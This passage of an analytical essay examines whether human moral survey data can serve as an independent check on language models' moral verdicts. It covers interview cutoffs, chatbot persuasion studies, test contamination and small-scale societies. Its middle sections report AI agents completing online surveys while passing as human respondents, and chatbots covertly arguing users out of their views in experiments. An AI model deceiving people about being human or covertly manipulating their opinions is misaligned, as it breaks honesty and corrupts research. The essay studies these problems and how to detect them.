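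A cutoff at ChatGPT's release excludes only one of the 102 surveys, India's. Interviewers worked there in June and July 2023, but the data is in a file labelled 2017–2022. The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* says the World Values Survey added India in its final update of the round, in April 2024. Researchers who rely on the label will include people interviewed seven months after ChatGPT appeared. This may not matter much here, since the interviews were face-to-face and in Hindi, at a time when chatbots were new. But researchers should still apply the cutoff to the date of each interview.

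ChatGPT's release seems the best cutoff for most purposes, with the GPT-3 date as a check on whether the results depend on that choice. A later cutoff would add little useful data. The next round of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, so that round and all later ones fall after ChatGPT's release.

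### Who is answering the newer surveys?

In recent data, chatbots may have influenced the people who answered, or may have answered in their place. The second problem has caused more dispute because so much behavioural research now recruits people online, through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that this problem threatens the validity of such research.

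The political scientist Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, showed that AI systems can complete online surveys while passing for human respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that this can happen but deny that he showed it happening on a scale that matters. They say Westwood and others conflate three cases: a person who gets a chatbot's help with an answer, an AI agent that somebody sends to a single survey, and an agent that maintains an account on a survey platform by itself. They think Westwood demonstrated only the second. They also object that he withheld his code. Publishing it could enable misuse, but they are right that others cannot check the result without it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's authors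 works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

Two studies of how often AI answers online surveys got very different results. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models, which had done much better on the same survey. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* covered seven platforms and found that between 6 and 41% of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

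It is hard to say which study is nearer the truth. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for Gordon's study and built the detector used in it, and that Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But only five AI systems completed the 125 surveys, 25 each, and someone trying to cheat might use something else. Gordon also recruited people with high approval ratings. In the other study, the in-person failure rate may understate how often careless people at home fail the tests, in which case the 41% would include many humans. Both studies found that the platform makes a large difference, so a researcher who wants a new human baseline has more to gain from choosing the platform well than from settling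 this dispute.

People who use a chatbot for part of a survey are probably more common than fully automated respondents. In a survey of around 800 people on Prolific, about a quarter said they sometimes used AI to help with open-ended answers and under 10% said they did so very often, usually because they needed help putting their thoughts into words, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing. Someone who lets a chatbot tidy a sentence may still have made the judgment alone, but that is less likely if the chatbot also supplies the reasons. Most of the classic moral surveys ask people to pick from a few options, so respondents have less reason to seek help, and those interviewed by telephone have little time to do so.

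AI respondents can inflate the apparent agreement between people and a model. Suppose real people agree with the model on 84% of questions, and AI respondents always answer as the model does. If 1% of the sample is AI, the apparent agreement is 84.2%, a difference too small to notice. At 16% it is 86.6%, and at 41% it is 90.6%. Scripted bots that click at random would instead pull agreement on yes-or-no questions down towards 50%. So a researcher can't correct for contamination without knowing what kind it is.

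### How far do chatbots move opinion?

Chatbots change people's minds in experiments, so recent surveys of real people may be a worse baseline than old ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans had chosen the issue and researched it beforehand. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In an earlier experiment with American voters, which PsyPost describes in *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

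In all of these experiments, the researchers set up conversations to persuade people, but ordinary chatbot use is mostly about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to approximate ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

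Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, infers from the lack of visible effects outside experiments that the laboratory results don't carry over. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts they will carry over easily. This seems right so far for politics, because people rarely look for someone to argue them out of their economic views, and a chatbot can't make them sit through the argument.

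Moral advice might be different, because people ask for it. The woman with the dead friend's manuscript raised the question herself and wanted an answer. Her conversation resembles neither the covert treatment nor the open one, and it isn't obvious which of the two results better predicts the effect on her. The chatbot isn't trying to persuade her, but she is paying attention and may not have made up her mind. We guess that the effect is between 1 and 21 points, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

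Other experiments suggest what kind of influence to expect. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 9 to 12 points on average in most versions. The effect was just as large when the AI was not told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, but much smaller when it could not use evidence. If moral views respond in the same way, chatbots should influence verdicts more when they depend on facts, as with animal testing. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident. A survey that records only yes or no would miss most of this change in confidence.

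The effect on a whole survey depends on how many respondents have had the relevant kind of conversation. If every such conversation shifts answers by the larger figure and in the same direction, the survey result moves by about 1 point when 5% of respondents have had one and by about 11 points when 53% have. The 1-point shift is roughly what one might fear for early 2023, and the 11-point shift is a worst case for today. The covert effect would add only about half a point if 53% of people were exposed to it for eight weeks. Nobody knows whether it would keep accumulating over several years.

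Ordinary polls are too small to detect an effect of about one percentage point. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by more than 4 points through chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 1 point on a question that divides people evenly, a pollster would need about 39,000 people in each poll. A new survey that matches an old one therefore rules out a large AI influence, but not a small one.

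### Why old and new answers differ anyway

Moral opinion was already changing before chatbots, so a change in the surveys would not by itself show that chatbots caused it. In the General Social Survey, support for gay marriage rose from 12% in 1988 to 47% by about 2010. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reports that the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022.

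A year later, the share of Americans who considered same-sex relations morally acceptable had dropped to 64%. ChatGPT came out between the two polls, but it is unlikely to have caused the drop. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* shows that the fall came mainly from Republicans, whose acceptance went from 56% to 41%. To cause this, ChatGPT would have had to change views mostly in one party within six months of its release, when most Americans did not yet use it regularly.

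The latest changes happened when a large part of the population was already using AI, so their timing doesn't rule it out as a cause. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five behaviours, including birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage, fell by six to nine points each between May 2025 and May 2026. But acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans, which is a strange pattern for a single cause and may partly reflect the small number of people in each group. Frank Newport of Gallup, writing about the trends up to 2025, says that the reasons people change their minds on these questions are not fully understood. Gallup can't fully explain the changes even with 25 years of annual polling, so a researcher with only one old survey and one new one is unlikely to be able to isolate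 the part due to AI.

The surveys themselves have also changed, almost exactly when we would want consistent methods to compare answers from before and after language models. Until 2018 the General Social Survey relied on face-to-face interviews. The pandemic forced it onto the web in 2021, and since 2022 it has mixed the two, with some interviews by telephone. People may admit different things online than they would to an interviewer in person. NORC, the research organisation that runs the survey, warns in *What's New in 2024* that changes since 2021 may be real or may result from the new methods. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* offers weights that make the web respondents and the others each match the population. These can correct for differences in who answered in each way, but not for the effect of answering online.

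The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2025, 56% of Americans told Gallup that the death penalty was morally acceptable, while 53% in a separate Gallup poll said they were in favour of it. That gap is small, but the major datasets differ much more in their questions. Participants may judge whether divorce is acceptable, rate how justifiable it is from one to ten, or choose which pedestrian to run over. A model could match people closely on one of these tasks and poorly on another.

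Older surveys often don't include the question a researcher needs. Gallup first asked about changing one's gender in 2021, not long before ChatGPT's release. Gallup's list, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Machine all lack questions about promises to the dying. A researcher could ask about such promises today, but the respondents would have lived with chatbots for four years. The best available substitute is to use old questions that resemble the new one, such as the items on loyalty, though the resemblance may not be close enough.

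Following the same individuals would remove some of these problems. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey does this, with rounds in 2012, 2020 and 2026, and also asks about media use, according to its project page, *World Value Survey*. Researchers can compare how each person's views changed between 2012 and 2020 with how they changed between 2020 and 2026. This removes differences between samples and any steady trend in a person's views. It does not separate any effect of language models from the effects of everything else that happened to the Dutch between 2020 and 2026, including a pandemic and a war in Europe.

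### What earlier respondents already had in common

Shared influences shaped people's moral views before they ever used a chatbot. In 2018 people were reading articles ranked by a search engine and posts selected by a social media company's software. Before that they had television, newspapers and sermons. The rise in support for gay marriage is evidence of shared influence, because tens of millions of Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds in the same direction within a generation for unconnected reasons.

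The Moral Machine data has the same feature on a larger scale. Awad and colleagues found that countries fell into three broad groups with similar preferences, which roughly followed geography and cultural tradition. A million players from one group are therefore equivalent to far fewer than a million independent judges. If the correlation between people's errors were only 0.1, the formula for the effective number of judges would give at most ten, however large the sample.

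This matters for the comparison with a model because developers train models on much of what those people were reading. A Norwegian who filled in the questionnaire in 2021 had taken in decades of news, fiction and argument, and some of that material, or translations of it, later went into pretraining. If the model gives the same answers as she did, both sets of answers may come from the same sources.

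## Does a model match human answers because it has already read them?

Chatbots can't have influenced people's answers to an old survey, but those answers have had more time to get into a model's training data. A model may match a survey from 2015 simply because it was trained on the results. This is a form of *test contamination*, in which a model's training data includes questions or answers later used to test it.

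In the best-known comparison of people and a model on moral questions, the model may have already read the human answers. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, took 464 short scenarios from five papers published between 2015 and 2022, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They gave GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios as examples and had it rate the 464 from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

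OpenAI has since retired that version of GPT-3.5, so the number is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still unclear what produced it. Dillion and colleagues tested whether the model had just memorised the scenarios. They also suggested another explanation, that moral judgments depend heavily on a few features that are easy to spot in a text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or had a vulnerable victim. A model that had learned to spot these features could do well without having seen any of the ratings. It would go wrong where loyalties conflict, as GPT-3.5 did when, unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team.

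A high correlation can also hide large differences, because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A model that rated every act exactly one point more harshly than people did would still have a correlation of 1. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) describes a preregistered re-test by Grizzard and colleagues in 2025. The average ratings again correlated almost perfectly, but the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

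### Changing a few words

One test for recall is to reword a scenario slightly so that its meaning changes. People who read it properly will change their ratings, but a model that is recalling the original may repeat the old answer.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios. In one original, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. In the new version, he does it to shave him. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. One of these, Centaur, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

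People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, the human average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, and the model's from 3.86 to 3.81. The correlations show the same pattern:

| Model | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between the model's own two sets of ratings |
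|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

People's ratings of the original and new scenarios had a correlation of 0.54, so their original ratings predicted their new ones about as well as GPT-4o-mini did after reading the new scenarios. In effect, the model was still rating the original scenarios. People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign on none.

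A model could reach the near-perfect agreement in the first column without having memorised anything or making fine moral distinctions. People rated every one of the original acts clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and 1.9. Going by the published averages, a judge who gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would also reach a correlation of 0.99.

The reworded scenarios are harder for any judge, because people's average ratings for most of them are near the middle of the scale. Some are also strange. In one, a man who originally stopped his wife from leaving home and seeing other people now stops her from leaving Earth and meeting aliens. A reader could easily mistake some of the changes for typing errors, although the instructions told both people and models that odd wordings were not mistakes.

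Even so, the models' failure doesn't show that they remembered the scenarios. Schröder and colleagues think that models generalise from text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. A model might never have seen the sentence about the elder and still have learned that stories in which someone cuts off an old man's beard are usually about humiliation. The test can't distinguish this kind of learned association from recall.

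Researchers can also do the opposite and change the words while keeping the moral content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes edits that remove a sentence of background or change an irrelevant detail such as the weather. A careful judge should give the same verdict after these edits. But they affect at most about a tenth of the text, so a model that knew the original would probably still recognise it, and a stable verdict is poor evidence against recall. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very small changes to the labels in driverless-car dilemmas could change which moral preferences a model seemed to have. A close match with people may therefore depend on which labels the researcher happened to use, which is a separate problem from recall.

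The results with reworded scenarios are the least likely in this section to hold for the models of late 2026. The four models that Schröder and colleagues tested are all old now, and Llama and Centaur already changed their ratings more than the two GPT models did. The AI company Imbue gave GPT-4 its own set of reworded moral scenarios and reports that the model got most of them right. It got a few wrong, including one where it failed to work out that an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose is an eye. People who tried the same scenarios also made many mistakes, often because they had misread them.

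### Hiding where a question came from

A model may also match human answers because it recognises the source of a question. Reddit has a large forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and models' training data includes a great deal of it. A model that recognises the format can predict how the forum's members would vote.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tried to remove these clues. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's typical language and structure. Then they asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the posts it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts.

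The model almost certainly had not memorised the other 93%, because Russo and colleagues chose posts that were too recent to be in the GPT models' training data at the time. GPT-4o-mini instead recognised a type of story, perhaps one with a wedding, a difficult mother-in-law and a narrator who hopes to be told she was right. It may also have said yes too easily. To check this, the researchers would have needed to mix in dilemmas from elsewhere and count how often the model wrongly attributed them to the forum.

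The filter has other limits. GPT-4o-mini may miss clues that one of the other nine models in the study would detect. The dilemmas that pass the filter may also be unusual. The models judged the retellings, while the forum's members judged the originals, so if GPT-4o-mini left out a detail that mattered to people, the two groups judged slightly different cases.

On the filtered dilemmas, the models' answers were close to people's when people largely agreed, and further away as people became more divided. Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. For the GPT models, the gap between the two averaged 0.25 and rose to about 0.34 on the most divisive dilemmas.

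This doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged the hard cases independently. A model that always gave the majority's answer, as Barnett's Dawn does with her friends, would also show a larger gap when people disagreed more. The gap would be 0.05 when 95% of people found the behaviour acceptable and 0.45 when 55% did. Russo and colleagues did find that on divisive dilemmas even the best models often settled on one answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

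### Answers that did not exist yet

The surest way to rule out recall is to use human answers that nobody had published when the developers gathered the training data. Another way is to compare models trained before and after the answers were published. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* does this for a survey covering 125 countries. If models do well because they have memorised the survey, those trained after it came out should make smaller errors. If the later models do no better, recall is unlikely to be helping them much. Smaller errors would be weaker evidence of recall, because the later models may simply be more capable.

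Ashokkumar and colleagues applied the idea to social science experiments in a 2026 *Nature* study. They collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. Each experiment had shown different groups different messages and compared their answers. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each message. The differences it predicted between groups correlated strongly with the real ones. In a 2024 version, described on a Stanford project page, the correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. Accuracy also stayed high for unpublished studies in the *Nature* version.

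GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If the model had been recalling the results, its estimates would have been roughly the right size, so the error is a further sign that it wasn't.

Recall is even less likely to explain the forecasts in a newer study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). It used only results first released in 2026 and only models with training or knowledge cutoffs before then, so the results can't have been in their training data. The models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers, using questions based on the researchers' preregistered plans. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were substantially better than assuming that every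 effect was zero. Some of this skill may come from interpreting the plans well, since a plan can reveal what the researchers hope to find.

Neither study was specifically about moral verdicts, but they make it hard to argue that models match people only by reproducing human answers from their training data. GPT-4 is an old model, but Vivalt's results suggest that newer models can also predict unpublished findings.

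These tests can stop working, though, once newer models have been trained on the test material. The Reddit posts from 2024 were new to the GPT models of the time, but developers may have trained later models on them. Schröder and colleagues published their reworded scenarios in a table with the human ratings, so a model that does well on them in late 2026 may have been trained on that table.

The ideal test would use moral judgments that people made before ChatGPT's release and that were never put online, such as answers on paper questionnaires stored at a university. To test later models too, researchers would have to keep the questions and answers private.

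### The same verdicts with different motives

Researchers can also check for recall by asking about more than the verdict. Wu and Dreher used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatments that never took place. She either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. For an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's moral character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models.

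The models mostly agreed with people that reporting the fraud showed better character than keeping quiet. In the comparison with the smaller group, each model's average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because each is based on only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. One small model reached 0.92 even though it rated going to a newspaper no higher than staying silent.

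But people and the models judged the doctors' motives differently. People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 points), while all five models thought the doctor who reported it was keener, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also suspected the doctor who reported it of more hostility towards the colleague, by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings of hostility showed small or inconsistent changes.

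If the models had memorised the earlier study's data, they should have got the motives right as well, since the same people had rated both. The mismatch counts against recall, but it doesn't show independence, and neither do the different reasons that Machidon and colleagues found. Perhaps people write about whistleblowers mainly as heroes, and the models picked up both the favourable verdict and the flattering motives from such writing. Post-training might also have made the models charitable about everyone. Wu and Dreher say that their data can't establish the cause.

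The study tested one story in English, and the newest of its five models date from 2025, so the gap may be different now. But there was little sign that the gap closes as models improve. The smallest model was closest to people on the wish to help others, mainly because its ratings changed little whatever the doctor did.

### Recall and generalisation

Suppose a researcher invents a case that nobody has written about. A man promises his dying sister that he will finish the crosswords she was compiling and send them to the village newsletter. After her death he finds he hates crosswords. A chatbot says he should finish them anyway.

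The chatbot can't be remembering a verdict on this case, because there wasn't one. But it has read much of what people have written about promises to the dying, and it may have generalised from that to what they would say about crosswords. If so, its answer still depends on human writing.

Barnett's Dawn could do the same if she spent years studying her three friends' old exams and then took the next exam alone in another room. She couldn't see their answers, but she would know how they think, so she could write down what most of them would have written. Her answers would add as little to theirs as if she had copied them, even though an invigilator would see no cheating.

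The tests in this section can rule out only a narrow form of the first route, in which the model has seen the questions or the human answers used to test it. They cannot rule out the broader form, in which the model learned from human writing what people tend to approve of and condemn. Finding no word-for-word overlap between the test and the training text doesn't rule it out either.

The success with unpublished experiments even makes the broader form more plausible. If a model can predict how people will respond to a message that it has never seen, it can presumably also predict what they will say about a new moral case. A good imitator would then agree with people on new questions about as often as an independent judge would, and no supply of fresh questions would tell the two apart. (That a model *can* predict people doesn't mean that it does so when someone asks for its own opinion,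 but its answers alone won't reveal which it is doing.)

Rewording a case is a better test of whether a model responds to the facts than of whether it remembers the case. A model's agreement with people counts as corroboration only if its verdict depends on what happened. GPT-4o-mini condemned the beard-cutting whether its purpose was to shame the elder or to shave him, so its agreement with people about the original scenario was almost worthless as evidence. A newer model that distinguishes the two meets this requirement, but a good imitator would too, because people's opinions also depend on the facts.

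This standard may be too strict, since people also learn their morals from others. The woman with the manuscript learned from her parents and from books that promises bind, and we don't usually say that she is only repeating them, though her judgment isn't fully independent of other people's either. The important question is whether a judge can use what they have learned to find fault with it. Some people who grew up among defenders of slavery came to reject it, partly by applying principles that the defenders accepted. If a model could do something similar, its dependence on human writing would matter much less.

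It would be hard to tell with the methods described so far whether a model is repeating human answers it was trained on, because the clearest examples of moral mistakes are ones that people have already recognised and written about at length. When a chatbot condemns slavery today, it may have worked out what was wrong with the arguments for it, but it has also been trained on the writing of abolitionists.

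## Can people with little exposure to AI provide the comparison?

Researchers can still put new questions to people with little exposure to AI. This helps with topics the old surveys left out, such as promises to the dying, because it is too late to ask the people who took those surveys. If a herder has never used a chatbot, and nobody she listens to has either, her view that such promises are binding didn't come from AI. An interviewer can also ask her what she means by her answer, which a researcher working from a 2018 questionnaire can't do.

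People with little exposure to AI can probably provide a baseline free of AI influence for a few more years. But they are harder to find than you would expect from a map of internet access, and their agreement with a model is often weaker evidence than it seems.

### Who has had little contact with AI?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, don't use the internet. In high-income countries 93% of people use it, compared with 32% in low-income ones. Use is also lower in the countryside (63%) than in towns (82%), and slightly lower among women than men.

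Many people who are online don't use AI either. By Microsoft's count, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised these figures in *微软报告* (2026).

These estimates are least reliable for the countries where a researcher would most want to use them. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts from its own anonymised usage data and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. When it has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average. It does this for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

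Someone who never goes online can still get advice from AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It also describes teachers who use AI to improve their lessons. So a farmer without internet access may hear an AI weather forecast by phone, and her children may hear a story about honesty that a chatbot wrote for their teacher. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, far more than use the internet.

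People with little exposure to AI can also be familiar with the text that models learn from. About 7% of people in high-income countries are offline. An 85-year-old Norwegian who has never used a computer still grew up with much of what went into the model. A herder in northern Namibia may have had little contact with either chatbots or the text they learn from, but most of what researchers know about moral judgment in such groups comes from anthropology.

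### Moral judgment in small-scale societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, compared the moral judgments of 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine.

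Each participant heard four short stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. In one story the character acted on purpose and in another by accident. In the remaining two, the character had either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what others would think of the character, each on a five-point scale.

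Across the ten societies together, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Ukraine, while the Himba and people on the Fijian island of Yasawa showed no significant overall effect. The effect also depended on the act, with the odds rising 20-fold for theft, 7-fold for poisoning and only 1.5-fold for eating forbidden food.

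In a second set of stories, people in every society judged a man less harshly if he hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it would toughen the person up. Insanity and honest mistakes made judgments much less harsh in Los Angeles but made no difference on Yasawa.

A researcher who had asked only Americans might have concluded that everyone excuses accidents, and mistaken a chatbot's agreement with Americans for agreement with humanity. Still, the figures for each society are rough, because each comes from about 32 people. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber complained of serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses in the study.

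Barrett himself later argued against concluding from these results that some societies simply care less about what people were thinking. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021), he and his co-author say that people everywhere take intentions into account in some situations and ignore them in others. They point out that societies differed about twice as much in how harshly they judged particular acts as in how much weight they gave to intent. But differences in harshness don't measure concern with intent. A better test is whether a society's concern with intent changed from one act to another. In the 2016 data it did, by about as much as the overall concern differed between societies (0.23 against 0.26 in the statistical model). The data therefore seem to show both that societies differ in how much weight they give to intent and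 that the difference depends heavily on the act.

Outsiders can easily misread answers like these. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. An interviewer who asked only about incest would conclude that intentions don't matter there. Yet the same people distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Astuti and Bloch argue that they do understand blame in the case of incest, but are also thinking about what would become of society, which is more troubling. If a chatbot disagreed with them, it might be answering a different question.

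The setting of a story also matters. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn an act less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. A villager might therefore judge a broken promise to a novelist in a foreign city less harshly than one to a neighbour, so researchers shouldn't simply translate the story of the manuscript.

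A second line of research uses anthropologists' written accounts of societies instead of interviews. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of a people's way of life, to find out whether 60 societies approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. In these they found 962 observations of approval or disapproval, and all but one showed approval. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid.

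The figure of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it sounds. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. For the average society, the records had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and the study didn't count a lack of evidence against the theory. An independent coder who didn't know the hypothesis agreed only moderately with the researchers about which passages counted, although they never disagreed about whether a passage was positive or negative.

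The larger difficulty for our purposes is that hardly anyone would expect a chatbot to disapprove of bravery or of helping one's family. People usually want moral advice when two such values conflict, and Curry and colleagues found only 18 other examples of conflict in all that text. Their definition of returning favours includes fulfilling a contract, so their results show that many societies approve of keeping agreements, but not whether those societies think an agreement still holds after the person it was made with has died.

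### When ten societies count as one

Suppose researchers find ten remote villages that all condemn breaking a deathbed promise. If the same mission once ran a school in each, the villagers may have learned this from the same teachers. Counting the villages as ten separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of counting both Chad and Beth when Chad copied from her.

Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*, after the statistician Francis Galton. Societies that share ancestors, or that have traded, intermarried or conquered one another, are not independent data points. Two societies may have the same custom because it works, or because both inherited it from common ancestors.

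Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem by drawing societies at random from six regions of the world, so that close neighbours don't dominate. This helps, but societies on different continents can still share a religion or a former colonial ruler. Nobody knows the average correlation between the societies' moral errors, but even a weak one would matter. By the formula for the effective number of judges, an average correlation of 0.02 would make the 60 societies equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and 0.1 would make them equivalent to about nine.

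Researchers can use language families to judge shared ancestry, and records of trade, missions and government to judge contact, which is better than just choosing societies that are far apart. They can then check whether the result holds when they count each cluster of related societies once. They should also treat the model as related to the societies whose writing it learned from. If a model learned mostly from writing in the Christian tradition, its agreement with a village that missionaries converted in 1900 comes partly from that shared tradition.

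### What does agreement with a distant group add?

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and there is much less text in the languages of poorer countries. A model has therefore had fewer chances to copy the views of people who speak those languages. This would lower c in the earlier copying formula, so agreement between these speakers and the model would be stronger evidence.

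Atari and colleagues (2023) found that a model's answers became less like people's as cultural distance from the United States grew. Newer models may do better, but we would expect this pattern if models mainly reflect the societies that wrote most of their training text. The pattern also makes agreement with a distant group harder to predict than agreement with Americans, and by Barnett's test, agreement is stronger evidence when nobody could have predicted it.

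However, a model's agreement with people who have had little exposure to AI may not be independent corroboration. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a horticultural people in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several in trolley problems, and GPT-4 strongly favoured saving the larger group in the driverless-car dilemmas described earlier. But most players of the Moral Machine also favoured the larger group, so GPT-4 may just be repeating the popular view. In that case, the agreement is really between the Nicaraguans and other humans, and a researcher could have found it without a model.

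The interesting questions are those on which a distant group disagrees with the people whose writing dominates the training data. Suppose researchers ask villagers from such a group 100 yes-or-no questions, and their answers match those from a survey of Americans on 70. A model that always repeated the American answer would match the villagers on none of the other 30. If it also made random errors one time in ten, it would match them on about three of the 30 and differ from both groups on about seven of the 70.

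Suppose the model's answers match the villagers' on 12 of the 30 questions, but differ from both groups' on only seven of the 70. Something other than random error is then making it agree with the villagers. The disputed questions may just be harder, so researchers should compare them with questions on which Americans are just as divided but the villagers agree with the American majority. If the difference remains, it is better evidence of independence than any overall agreement rate. It could still have another explanation, such as post-training that taught the model to be tolerant of other cultures.

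The model may also have been trained on descriptions of the villagers. The archive that Curry and colleagues used has at least 1,200 pages of description for each of the 60 societies they studied. Barrett and colleagues published the full text of their stories and put their data online, so a model from 2026 may have been trained on the Himba answers. Few of these peoples wrote much in their own languages, but outsiders have written about them at length. A people that no outsider has described would be a better choice, but then researchers would know little about its ancestry, its contacts or how its members understand a question.

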